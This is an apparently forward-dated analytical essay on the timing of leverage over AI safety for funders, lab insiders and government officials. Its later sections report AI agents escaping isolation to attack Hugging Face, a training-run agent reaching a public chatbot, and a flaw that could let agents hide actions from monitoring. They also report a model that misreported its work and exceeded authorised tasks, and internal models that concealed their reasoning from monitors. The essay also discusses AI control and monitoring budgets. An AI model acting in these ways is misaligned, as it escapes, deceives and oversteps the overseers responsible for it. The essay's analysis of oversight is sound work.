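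The co-founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their shares is not legally binding, and they have not decided who will receive the money. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts that let donors recommend grants later and are not required to pay out each year.

Nobody has reserved these fortunes for AI safety, and charities working on global poverty and animal welfare hope for a share. But even 1 per cent of the Anthropic fund and the employees' money each year would give AI safety about $1.4 billion, more than Coefficient Giving's expected total for 2026.

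The value of the pledges could change a lot before anyone spends the money. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed two trading days later at $87.64, a fall of 21 per cent. Over a longer period, though, waiting has been very profitable. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the co-founders' pledges at $37.8 billion early in 2026, about a third of their value at the listing.

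Savings held as shares in AI companies should be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when a funder would want more money but have the least time to spend it. The shares could also collapse in value after a serious accident, just as safety work became more urgent. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

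Existing donors have a reason to give sooner if they expect new money to arrive. Jeff Kaufman, a director at SecureBio, argued in late 2025 that a donor's dollar is worth more this year if a lot of money will reach the cause next year. Coefficient Giving similarly argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so funding them now prepares them to use the larger sums that may follow. Organisations risk expanding for money that never comes, but longer grants reduce this risk. For example, Coefficient Giving staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

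### Whether late money can buy AI labour

The best argument for saving is that funders may soon be able to buy research without hiring anyone. The hourly rates in the study by Chen and colleagues are $4 for an agent and $150 for a human researcher. At those rates, $1 million buys about 6,700 hours of a person's work or 250,000 hours of agents' work, not counting the cost of the GPUs. If agents become able to run whole research projects, a funder with $1 billion in reserve could pay for more work in a few months than today's field does in years.

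AI systems that could do research cheaply would overturn one of the most pessimistic guesses in the 2022 model, that extra money would barely increase research after the fire alarm. Cook gives that research an exponent of 0.05, so ten times as much money produces only 12 per cent more of it. With the ordinary exponent of 0.3, the same increase in money doubles the research. Cook had in mind a few skilled people, perhaps inside one company, whom extra money could hardly help. Cheap AI research would remove that bottleneck, but others would remain.

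If the leading company keeps its best systems to itself, as Cotra fears, outsiders will only be able to buy the labour of older models, however much money they have. Cook and Corlouer expected in 2022 that the most useful technical work might have to take place in highly secure environments, and that companies close to AGI would become warier of outside influence. They also saw reasons why spending late could be effective. Everyone would know more about what AGI looked like, some people would be more willing to listen, and funders could carry out plans they had already refined.

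Someone also has to check the agents' work. If a person needs one hour to review every 100 hours of it, the 250,000 hours would need 2,500 hours of review, well over a year for one full-time expert. At $150 an hour this would cost $375,000, which the funder could easily afford, but experts able to do it in the middle of a crisis might be impossible to find. Even correct results would achieve little unless people inside the company trusted the outsiders who sent them.

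Time may be the tightest limit. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation, which is very fast for a grant of that size. Even at that speed, more than half of a six-month crunch time would pass before the work started if a funder needed a month to be convinced that crunch time had begun and two months after approval to arrange computing power and staff. The Anthropic co-founders may be unable to sell some of their shares until November 2027, and Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive that year.

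Most of these obstacles are easier to remove in advance. A funder can pay now for software that runs and checks large numbers of agents, reviewers who know how to use it, and agreements that secure computing power and access to models. It can also keep part of its reserve in cash and agree with recipients beforehand on the conditions for releasing the money. A large reserve makes sense only after somebody has paid for the means to use it. In the two-period example with a 50 per cent chance of early arrival, preparations that raised late money from half as effective to twice as effective would cut the best amount to spend now from $91 million to $40 million.

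Forethought thinks funding has the most leverage when full automation of AI research is closer to ten years away than two. This fits the reasoning above, since a longer wait leaves more time to prepare. A funder who expects automation within two years should probably keep only a modest reserve for AI labour and spend most of the rest on existing teams. Those teams can use some of the money for AI labour too, and Coefficient Giving is already encouraging its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets.

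### Signs of spending too slowly or too fast

Turning away good applicants is the clearest sign that a funder is spending too slowly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recalls in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support. The same spending rate could therefore have been too high in 2021 and too low in 2025.

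Another sign that a funder is spending too slowly is a fortune that grows faster than its owner gives it away, a problem Moskovitz and Tuna have had for years. The OpenAI Foundation is a more extreme case. In 2025 it granted about $1 for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year, though it had only just emerged from a restructuring, and selling a large stake in a private company takes time.

A funder's shortage of staff can also delay spending. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. It has responded by hiring, shortening its investigations and requiring only one approval besides the investigator's for a typical grant. It has also opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new AI safety initiatives, because it cannot fund organisations that don't yet exist. Funders short of staff can pass money to other grantmakers, which is quicker than building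 a team.

Spending too fast is harder to notice than spending too slowly, because a large grant looks like progress when it is announced. The evidence comes a year later, when recipients still have most of the money or have used it to hire from one another at higher salaries. Quick approvals become a concern if more grants fail because of problems that a longer investigation would have caught. A funder is also spending too fast if it can't keep its promises for later years unless AI shares hold their value.

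The KSL article *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* quotes Kumar Garg, who runs the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy, saying that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Before raising its budget, a funder could ask each recipient whom it would hire with 50% more money, and what it would lose if the money came a year later. If few recipients can name anyone, the funder should spend more on finding founders and managers before it makes larger grants. If many describe work that a year's delay would make too late, the funder is already spending too slowly.

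## Lab employees: when they can change a deployment decision

The company that trains a model decides whether to use a safety technique, even if a donor paid someone to invent it. The company's employees are closest to that decision. An engineer who builds a monitoring system, a tester whose results can delay a launch, an adviser the chief executive trusts, and a researcher who threatens to resign can all affect it, but at different times.

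### Four sources of influence

Most safety employees influence a lab by doing safety work. They might train a model to report honestly on what it has done, or write software that flags misbehavior by AI agents. This work can help even if the company's strategy stays the same. It helps most before and during the training of an important model, while engineers can still change the model. Some of it also stays useful, because a team can adapt this year's monitoring software to next year's model.

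People who run safety tests have the most influence in the weeks before a launch, if the company has already said which results would stop it. If it hasn't, managers with customers waiting can respond to a bad score by deciding that the bar was too high. Tests before a public release can also come too late. When transformative AI is close, the most important use of a new model may be AI research inside the company, which can start months before any release. Testers then have influence only if the company also needs their approval to use the model internally.

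Advisers have the most influence before leaders commit to a launch date or a budget, and just after something goes wrong. Between those times, leaders can agree with a warning and still delay acting on it.

A threat to leave or speak out is strongest when many hard-to-replace employees make it together. One person can usually make such a threat only once, because a company is unlikely to trust a known whistleblower with sensitive work again. Companies also tend to reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, so a junior employee may never see the evidence worth reporting. An employee who waits for indisputable evidence may act too late to change the decision.

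### Ten people in a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Shlegeris considers how much insiders could do with almost no support. He imagines a rushed AI company whose leaders sometimes talk about the risks of AI but, unlike ten of their employees, don't take seriously the danger that their own models might work against them. A cautious company, he suggests, might aim for less than a 1 per cent chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of deployment. The ten employees can't impose such a standard. They can only make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them.

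Their measures therefore have to use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines the team having 3 per cent of the company's computing power. The measures must also put almost no burden on anyone else, because the company will drop a safeguard that makes another team's work harder. The ten can use complicated techniques if they handle the complications themselves. This is one reason Shlegeris favours research on AI control, which tries to prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it. He thinks the ten should also collect evidence of danger to persuade their colleagues, and work towards a model that people could trust with more of the research.

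To illustrate with invented figures, suppose AI agents working inside the company use 20 per cent of its computing power, and monitoring an agent takes 5 per cent as much computing power as the agent uses. Monitoring every agent would then take 1 per cent of the company's computing power. A team with a budget of 3 per cent could do this and have two-thirds left for research. A team with 0.3 per cent could monitor only 30 per cent of the agents' activity, so it would have to guess which parts were most dangerous.

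Readers of the essay disagreed about the 3 per cent. Ten people in a company with 1,000 researchers are 1 per cent of the research staff. The commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise his estimate argued that the team would get more than its share because some safety projects, such as monitoring internal use, are so easy to justify. A critic with experience at Google started from the same 1 per cent but lowered it to perhaps 0.3 per cent, because safety teams usually need less computing power than teams that train models, and because the company would value their work less. He still thought a team could do useful work with that.

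Another critic compared the 3 per cent with OpenAI's 2023 offer to give its Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. By this critic's account, OpenAI then withdrew the offer. Spread evenly, the offer came to 5 per cent of the 2023 total each year. Once a company's computing power has grown by more than two-thirds, 3 per cent of it is worth more than that. Shlegeris's careless company would then be giving its safety team more computing power each year than OpenAI had promised a team it publicly promoted.

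The critic with experience at Google objected more fundamentally that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without making someone else's work harder. Even a simple safeguard can break a complicated system, and the people who install it have to keep asking colleagues for information. Shlegeris's side replied that the ten would mostly work on AI systems used inside the company, and that Google's products are unusually complicated. The critic then accepted that the ten could probably check agents' records afterwards without disrupting much, especially if the checks also produced information the company wanted. Another reader suggested safeguards that improve the product, for example by catching attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules.

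The critics also doubted that ten ordinary safety researchers would have the political skill to do any of this. The reply was that at least some of them would need to be unusually skilled. That makes the scenario harder to plan for, since companies rarely choose safety researchers for their political skill.

Secrecy could make even a skilful team of ten employees ineffective. The company might stop departments from sharing information, stop hiring people who worry about AI risk, or automate so much that a few trusted people could run the main project without telling anyone else. One reply was that information already flows badly in any fast-moving organisation with more than 1,000 people, even when nobody is hiding it. If so, the ten should spend their early months finding out who runs which system, before they need to know urgently.

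These objections rule out most of what the ten might hope to do, but not monitoring, which is useful and takes fairly few resources. Shlegeris adds that people outside the company can help, since there will be far more of them, by developing techniques that a tiny team could use straight away. If one careless company is far ahead, its more careful rivals could also develop such techniques, giving up some work on their own models to do so.

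In the essay, Shlegeris also suggests that an additional safety employee matters more at some companies than at others. He usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff. He thinks an extra person adds much less at Anthropic, where many colleagues would already try to put sensible safeguards in place, though it may still be a good place to do research that other companies can use.

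### Letters, resignations and dismissals

Employees had their clearest victory in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and most of the board left. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* attributes his return to employees' support.

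The OpenAI staff letter probably secured Sam Altman's return as chief executive, although investors were also pressing for it. Nine in ten employees had signed, including the people who built the products, and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. These conditions might not help employees who wanted to stop a profitable launch. The letter weakened the board, which had the formal power to remove the chief executive, so safety staff can't assume that a powerful workforce will be on their side.

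The safety resignations of 2024 had much less effect. In the spring, many safety-focused employees left OpenAI after losing confidence that its leaders would prioritise safety enough. They included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI then dissolved. In the discussion of *Ten people on the inside*, one reader counts about six people who publicly criticised the company's attitude to risk as they left. Shlegeris says most of the people he has talked to left mainly because they found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. A former OpenAI employee adds that distrust of the leadership was a significant reason for leaving, but specific safety policies were not.

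The departures helped change one OpenAI policy. Until May 2024, the company used departing employees' financial interests to make them sign agreements not to criticise it. A public outcry forced it to stop, which made later warnings easier. But the policy concerned employment contracts, and there is no comparable evidence that the resignations stopped or delayed a model's release.

In July 2026, employees launched *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition whose demands no single company could meet alone, with more than 1,100 signatures. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 signatories were from OpenAI. That was a far smaller share of the workforce than in 2023, because OpenAI had grown to thousands of employees. Jasmine Wang, one of the petition's writers, had coined the term "pacing". In September, Dario Amodei used the same language in his essay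 *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed with him.

The petition may have given the two chief executives a phrase to use and evidence that their own staff would support a slowdown. It is less clear that it changed any decision, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the same month, which gave both men another reason to call for caution, and OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. Still, a petition across companies suits the problem better than a threat against one employer, because each company's leaders can say they would slow down if their rivals did.

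Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni wrote their letter in October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them. Between them, they had held most of the kinds of influence an insider can have. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni says he was talking with board members and senior executives about industry-wide commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable by people.

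OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason for the dismissals. Korbak and colleagues write that they followed the company's norms while it was still making up its policies for the investigation. They fear that their former colleagues will now be afraid to raise concerns or work with outsiders. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says the researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information and committed a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter mentioned. It denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns.

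Nobody outside the company can settle this without the evidence from its investigation. But the dismissals could discourage other employees whichever account is right, because all three regularly dealt with outsiders as part of their work. In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Wang warns remaining staff that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

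The letter asked OpenAI to honour Altman's pledge on embedded evaluators. OpenAI replied that it was already finalising contracts, and the agreements it announced in November gave evaluators less access than Altman had promised. Lawmakers also noticed the dismissals, so the three may yet have more influence through government than they did through their former employer.

### The pauses of 2026

No employee threatened to leave before OpenAI paused training in the summer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

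OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, according to Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). Leaders made the decision, and the victim's disclosure meant they had to explain themselves in public. Safety staff helped investigate the incident, so they had a say in what the company learned from it. Nothing suggests that the company would have paused in June on their advice alone.

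Employees seem to have mattered more in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training, testing and any use of its most capable models that involved outside tools. The company detected the problem itself, with the kind of software Shlegeris's ten people would build.

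Such software is limited because somebody has to believe the alarm and have the authority to stop an expensive run. A safety team could shorten the delay between the alarm and the shutdown by agreeing in advance that the engineer on duty may stop a run without asking a manager.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, at most eleven days after the incident. Before restarting, OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. An employee who wanted stricter conditions could have argued for them while OpenAI was deciding, but an outsider wouldn't have known about the decision until OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened.

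METR and Redwood Research also reported in October that an earlier review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two organisations hadn't checked the fixes.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is the best evidence for the influence of people who run tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor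 on two safety evaluations. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

The test results were probably necessary, since the company would otherwise have had no particular reason to hold back this model, but they may not have been sufficient. OpenAI had faced two months of criticism over its agents, and Altman had just called for a slower pace, so another embarrassing incident would have been unusually damaging. The faults would also have annoyed customers, who don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. Jain described a trade-off between a model's persistence on difficult tasks and its staying within limits, so safety staff and some product staff could have reached the same conclusion. Testers would find it harder to stop a dangerous model that all its users liked.

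Advisers waited much longer for a result. The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. A senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026, more than three and a half years after the first warnings and one month after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and is one of the world's most targeted organisations.

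The incident probably explains the timing better than the warnings do. The warnings may still have helped, because people who had spent years studying the weaknesses would know where to send the engineers. An adviser who expects to lose an argument can therefore prepare for the next emergency by writing down what the company should do, how many people it would take and who should lead them.

### Whether insiders' influence peaks late

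As AI takes over research, more of the important decisions may be made inside the leading company, which would give people there more to influence. But three changes could reduce most employees' influence before that happens.

Automation is the most direct threat to employees' leverage. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the figure does not mean it could have dismissed a quarter of its researchers. Still, the increase was fast enough that it is reasonable to ask when labs will stop fearing threats to resign.

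Automation at first makes each researcher more valuable. If AI doubles what someone produces, the company loses twice as much when she leaves. The loss falls once AI can continue her work without her. It equals *s*(1 − *a*), where *s* is her output with AI as a multiple of her output without it, and *a* is the share of her output with AI that the company could keep if she left. The figures below are only illustrative. For *s*, the second row uses the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues inferred for AI's effect on the speed of progress. For *a*, it uses Anthropic's 26 per cent, which is too high because not all of that work could continue without people.

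| Stage | Output with AI (*s*) | Share the company could keep (*a*) | Loss if she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful AI | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| AI leads some research | 1.7 | 26% | 1.26 |
| AI could do half alone | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| AI could do nearly all of it | 10 | 95% | 0.5 |
| Full automation | Any | 100% | 0 |

With these figures, employees' bargaining power peaks when AI could do about half the work alone. Other figures would move the peak, but bargaining power always falls to zero at full automation. An employee who waits until the last months before superhuman AI to make a threat may find that the company no longer needs her.

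Safety staff have less of this power because a company can lose them without falling behind in capabilities, so they depend on support from the people who train the models and build the products. The three dismissed researchers ended their letter by reminding OpenAI that it "is nothing without its people", a slogan that staff used in 2023. The slogan was close to true then, but it becomes less so as AI does more of the work.

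Secrecy is also likely to grow, partly for good reasons. For years, anyone who could see OpenAI's code could also see the details of many of its projects. The same access that helped spies also helped safety staff notice what other teams were doing. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom the Justice Department accuses of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. If a company tightens access after such a case, its safety staff may know less about other teams' work, even if they asked for better security themselves.

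AI systems may also become harder for employees to understand. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites sources who say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them. Testers would then have less convincing evidence to show a chief executive when it mattered most.

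The third change is competition. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). Under the old promise, an employee who showed that the safeguards were inadequate could demand a pause. Now she also has to show that the company is far enough ahead, and she may have no way of knowing how good a rival's unreleased models are.

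Leaders can still choose to stop. A spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. An employee can persuade a leader who is willing to stop, but she no longer has a rule to hold an unwilling leader to.

In late November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some employees wanted to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. If a company stops releasing its best models, the tests required before a public release lose most of their importance, and the people who control internal use become more influential.

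Influence may therefore peak late for only some insiders. If a handful of trusted people run an automated research project, each of them could have more influence than any employee has today, while everyone else has almost none. The amount of research a safety team could do would also depend less on its headcount and more on its share of the company's computing power, which it would use to run AI researchers. A team with 3 per cent of that computing power could do ten times as much safety research as a team with 0.3 per cent. Staff have the best chance of securing a larger share before research is automated, while the company still needs their goodwill.

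Most insiders' influence probably peaks well before full automation, while the company still needs people for much of its research. If full automation comes at Greenblatt's median date of March 2031, a newcomer who needs three years to have an effect would need to start well before March 2028. If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, that newcomer is already too late. The people with influence would then be those already inside and experienced specialists who can be useful within weeks.

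### The costs and benefits of joining early

Joining a lab has benefits besides influence over its leaders. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* lists access to unreleased models, large amounts of computing power and able colleagues, all of which can improve research. Published work can also help other companies. Former employees have little trouble finding good jobs, and a wide range of people respect their opinions. One OpenAI whistleblower testified before a Senate committee.

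However, many more people want these jobs than the labs can hire, so the next candidate might have done the work nearly as well. Most employees also have to work on other people's ideas. AI control, for instance, began at Redwood Research, and the labs adopted it later. A researcher with an unusual idea may do more by developing it elsewhere and then persuading a lab to adopt it.

The most serious drawback of working at a lab is that a safety researcher might help the company build dangerous AI sooner. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and is three years from transformative AI. If its progress is proportional to the number of researchers, one more brings the date forward by about 1.1 days. Suppose also that every extra month of preparation would reduce the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point. A researcher who works on capabilities would then add about 0.018 percentage points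 of risk. If only a tenth of a safety researcher's work speeds up progress, she adds about 0.002 points, and her work has to reduce risk by more than that to be worth doing.

These numbers are invented, and the real added risk could be much higher if the employee works on a safety technique that also makes models more useful. Training models on people's judgements of their answers, for example, made them easier to control but also made them much better products. An employee who joined one year before transformative AI would add only a third as much risk as one who joined three years before, though she might also arrive too late to influence anything.

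A safety researcher's presence can make a company look safer than it is. The company can publicise her research while ignoring its conclusions, or move her to a project that mainly helps it sell a product. This may be hard for her to notice from the inside. She could check by asking each year which decision would have been different without her team. If she can't name one, her work may be doing less good for the world than her reputation does for the company.

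Her own views may change as well. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* warns that people drift towards the opinions of those around them, and the typical lab employee may worry less about future AI than she does. She may come to see the risks more accurately, since her colleagues know things she didn't. But her shares in the company give her a reason to accept reassuring arguments, and they often reward her for staying longer. Shares she can sell freely create less of this pressure, so Anthropic's stock market listing should weaken it once employees can sell. The pressure remained stronger at OpenAI, which was still privately owned.

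These effects are gradual, so the best time for an employee to guard against them is before she starts the job. She can write down what would make her leave, such as the company dropping a particular safeguard, and give the list to a friend who doesn't work in AI. She can save enough to live for a year without a salary. Before accepting the offer, she can ask who can stop a training run, whether anyone tests models before staff use them internally, and what she may discuss with outside researchers. She should get the last answer in writing, because the three researchers OpenAI dismissed believed they knew what they were allowed to discuss.

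## Government officials: building powers before they are needed

A lab employee who thinks a model is too dangerous has to persuade someone at the company to stop. A government official may be able to order the company to stop, but only if a law gives her that power, her office employs people who can judge the evidence, and somebody tells her what the company is doing. Governments usually take years to arrange these things, but once they have, they can sometimes act in days.

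The officials who build a government's powers are often not the ones who use them in a crisis. An official who drafted one clause of a law in 2023 may have determined what her successor can demand in 2027, even if she no longer works on AI.

### Steady careers and sudden openings

In August 2026 one writer on policy careers argued that, because of AI, a handful of policy windows could account for most of what a person in policy ever achieves. Policy windows are short periods in which a government will adopt a proposal that was politically impossible before. The writer thought AI would probably be able to automate AI research fully in around four years, with about a 10 per cent chance of this within one. Most career advice assumes that the world will change slowly, which the writer considered obsolete. On that assumption an official might earn two "impact points" a year for 30 years, perhaps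 a few more once she is senior, and it makes sense to spend the early years on qualifications.

Nobody can predict when these windows will open. One recommendation is therefore to continue slow work, such as drafting laws and building coalitions, while staying close to decision-makers and being ready to drop everything else when a window opens. Failed proposals are also worth retrying, because one that officials ignored in March 2026 might have succeeded by August.

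Whether a two-year master's degree is worthwhile depends heavily on which picture is right. In the steady career, the student gives up 4 of her 60 points, and the degree makes up for this if each later year is about 7 per cent more productive. If the same 60 points instead come in windows scattered at random over the next four years, she would miss half the windows on average, and the degree would have to double what she achieves in the rest.

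The writer reports seeing many people go from knowing very little about a narrow policy question to being leading experts on it within 12 months, partly because some questions are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start. This is encouraging, but it describes only people who succeeded. Nobody has counted those who gave up a degree for a policy opportunity that never came, or who were in the right office when one came but had nothing useful to propose.

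### What governments had ready in March 2020

The writer models a policy window on March 2020, when Covid-19 forced governments to make enormous decisions within days. In this account, some of the most influential people had spent years preparing pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted quickly. They were not necessarily the most qualified epidemiologists.

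Much of what looked improvised that spring relied on work that governments and scientists had done earlier. Ministers made England's lockdown regulations within three days of the prime minister's announcement because a 1984 public health law already let them. The furlough scheme, which paid the wages of people who couldn't work, was new to Britain, but the tax office could run it within a month because it had collected payroll data from employers in real time since 2013. Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of a vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome. They already knew from years of work on MERS, a related virus, how to stabilise the protein that the vaccine targeted.

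South Korea is perhaps the clearest case of officials preparing a power in time. After a MERS outbreak in 2015, it changed the law so that regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency. In late January 2020, with only a few known COVID-19 cases, officials asked companies to develop a test, and they approved the first one about a week later. But preparation can also get in the way if it suits a different emergency. In the United States, emergency rules initially made it harder for laboratories to use their own tests, just as the government's test kits turned out to be faulty. Regulators relaxed the rules at the end of February.

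Some important decisions were improvised. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for vaccine production before trials had finished, began in May 2020 without a ready-made plan. But it too needed scientists with candidate vaccines and a regulator that already had the power to authorise them early.

The pandemic is therefore evidence for the advice to be in position, but weaker evidence that officials can manage without preparation. Governments could count cases and deaths during the pandemic, whereas an AI company might be the only organisation that knew its research had been automated. The pandemic also lasted for years, so an official who was useless in March 2020 could still help in 2021, but she would have no second chance if crunch time for AI lasted six months.

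### Five years to build powers in Brussels

The European Union's AI Act shows how long the slow stage can take.

| Date | Step | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | – |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement | 2 years 7 months |
| 21 May 2024 | National governments give final approval | 3 years 1 month |
| 1 August 2024 | The law enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
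| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for companies that make general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 5 years 3 months |

The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power today's chatbots. Lawmakers wrote most of those rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when work on the law was already well under way. If they had started a new law that month and it had taken as long as this one, the Commission would have received its powers in about March 2028. The work officials began in 2021 on a different problem therefore saved about nineteen months.

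The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it could also recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes his remarks as the first public mention of a recall in connection with actual incidents.

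The Commission's AI Office first used its powers less than four weeks after getting them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first requests for information to 24 August, whereas Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes requests to makers of general-purpose models as legally binding, with the maximum fine for anyone who ignores them, even though they are titled "Simple request for information" and companies may ignore a simple request about some other AI systems. More than thirty companies received one, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Most of the requests concerned copyright and training data, but in a smaller set the Office asked the makers of some of the most advanced models about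 security, outside testing and monitoring.

Progress was slower after that. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face three weeks before the powers began. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their incidents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted her staff had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

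By 4 December, almost five months after the attack, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people who expected it to open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

It is also unclear whether the law covers what happened. The Act exempts research, and lawyers argue that this exemption includes models still in testing. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised this question in October. Bloomberg's sources think the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, Europe spent five years building powers that don't apply during the most dangerous period, when a company uses an unreleased model for its own research. Officials might do more good by working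 to close that gap now than by joining the investigation.

Staffing also limits what officials can do. An open letter described in Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, points out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Its signatories, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. An official can demand a document within weeks, but it takes longer to recruit people who would notice what was missing from it, particularly when frontier labs want to hire the same people.

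### A testing institute that has to ask

Britain built expertise first and left legal powers for later. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in 2025. Leading companies agreed at a summit in 2023 to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had still not done so. In November 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published the results of their pre-release tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This was about 19 months after the first funding announcement, less than a third of the time the EU needed to get its enforcement powers.

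By 2026 the institute was testing some of the most capable models in the world. But its staff had no legal power to demand access to a model, see a company's internal records or delay a launch, even if a test showed that the model was dangerous.

Companies still have reasons to cooperate with the institute. It can draw on secret intelligence about hackers and weapons that a private evaluator may never see, and a company that shuts it out would look as if it had something to hide. These reasons are strongest while a company still wants to release its models and have a good reputation with governments. If it kept its best model for internal research and was racing a rival, it might decide that three weeks of outside testing was too long a delay.

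Joining the institute lets someone start early and learn a skill that stays useful. Testers could advise ministers in a crisis, or move to a regulator if Parliament ever created one. Ministers would still need another way to make the company obey.

### Old laws used in a hurry

The United States, which had no general law on frontier AI, took the fastest compulsory action of 2026. On 12 June the government announced export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to suspend all use of the models by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and the company disabled customer access to both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major use of export control law on AI models themselves, rather than on chips or hardware.

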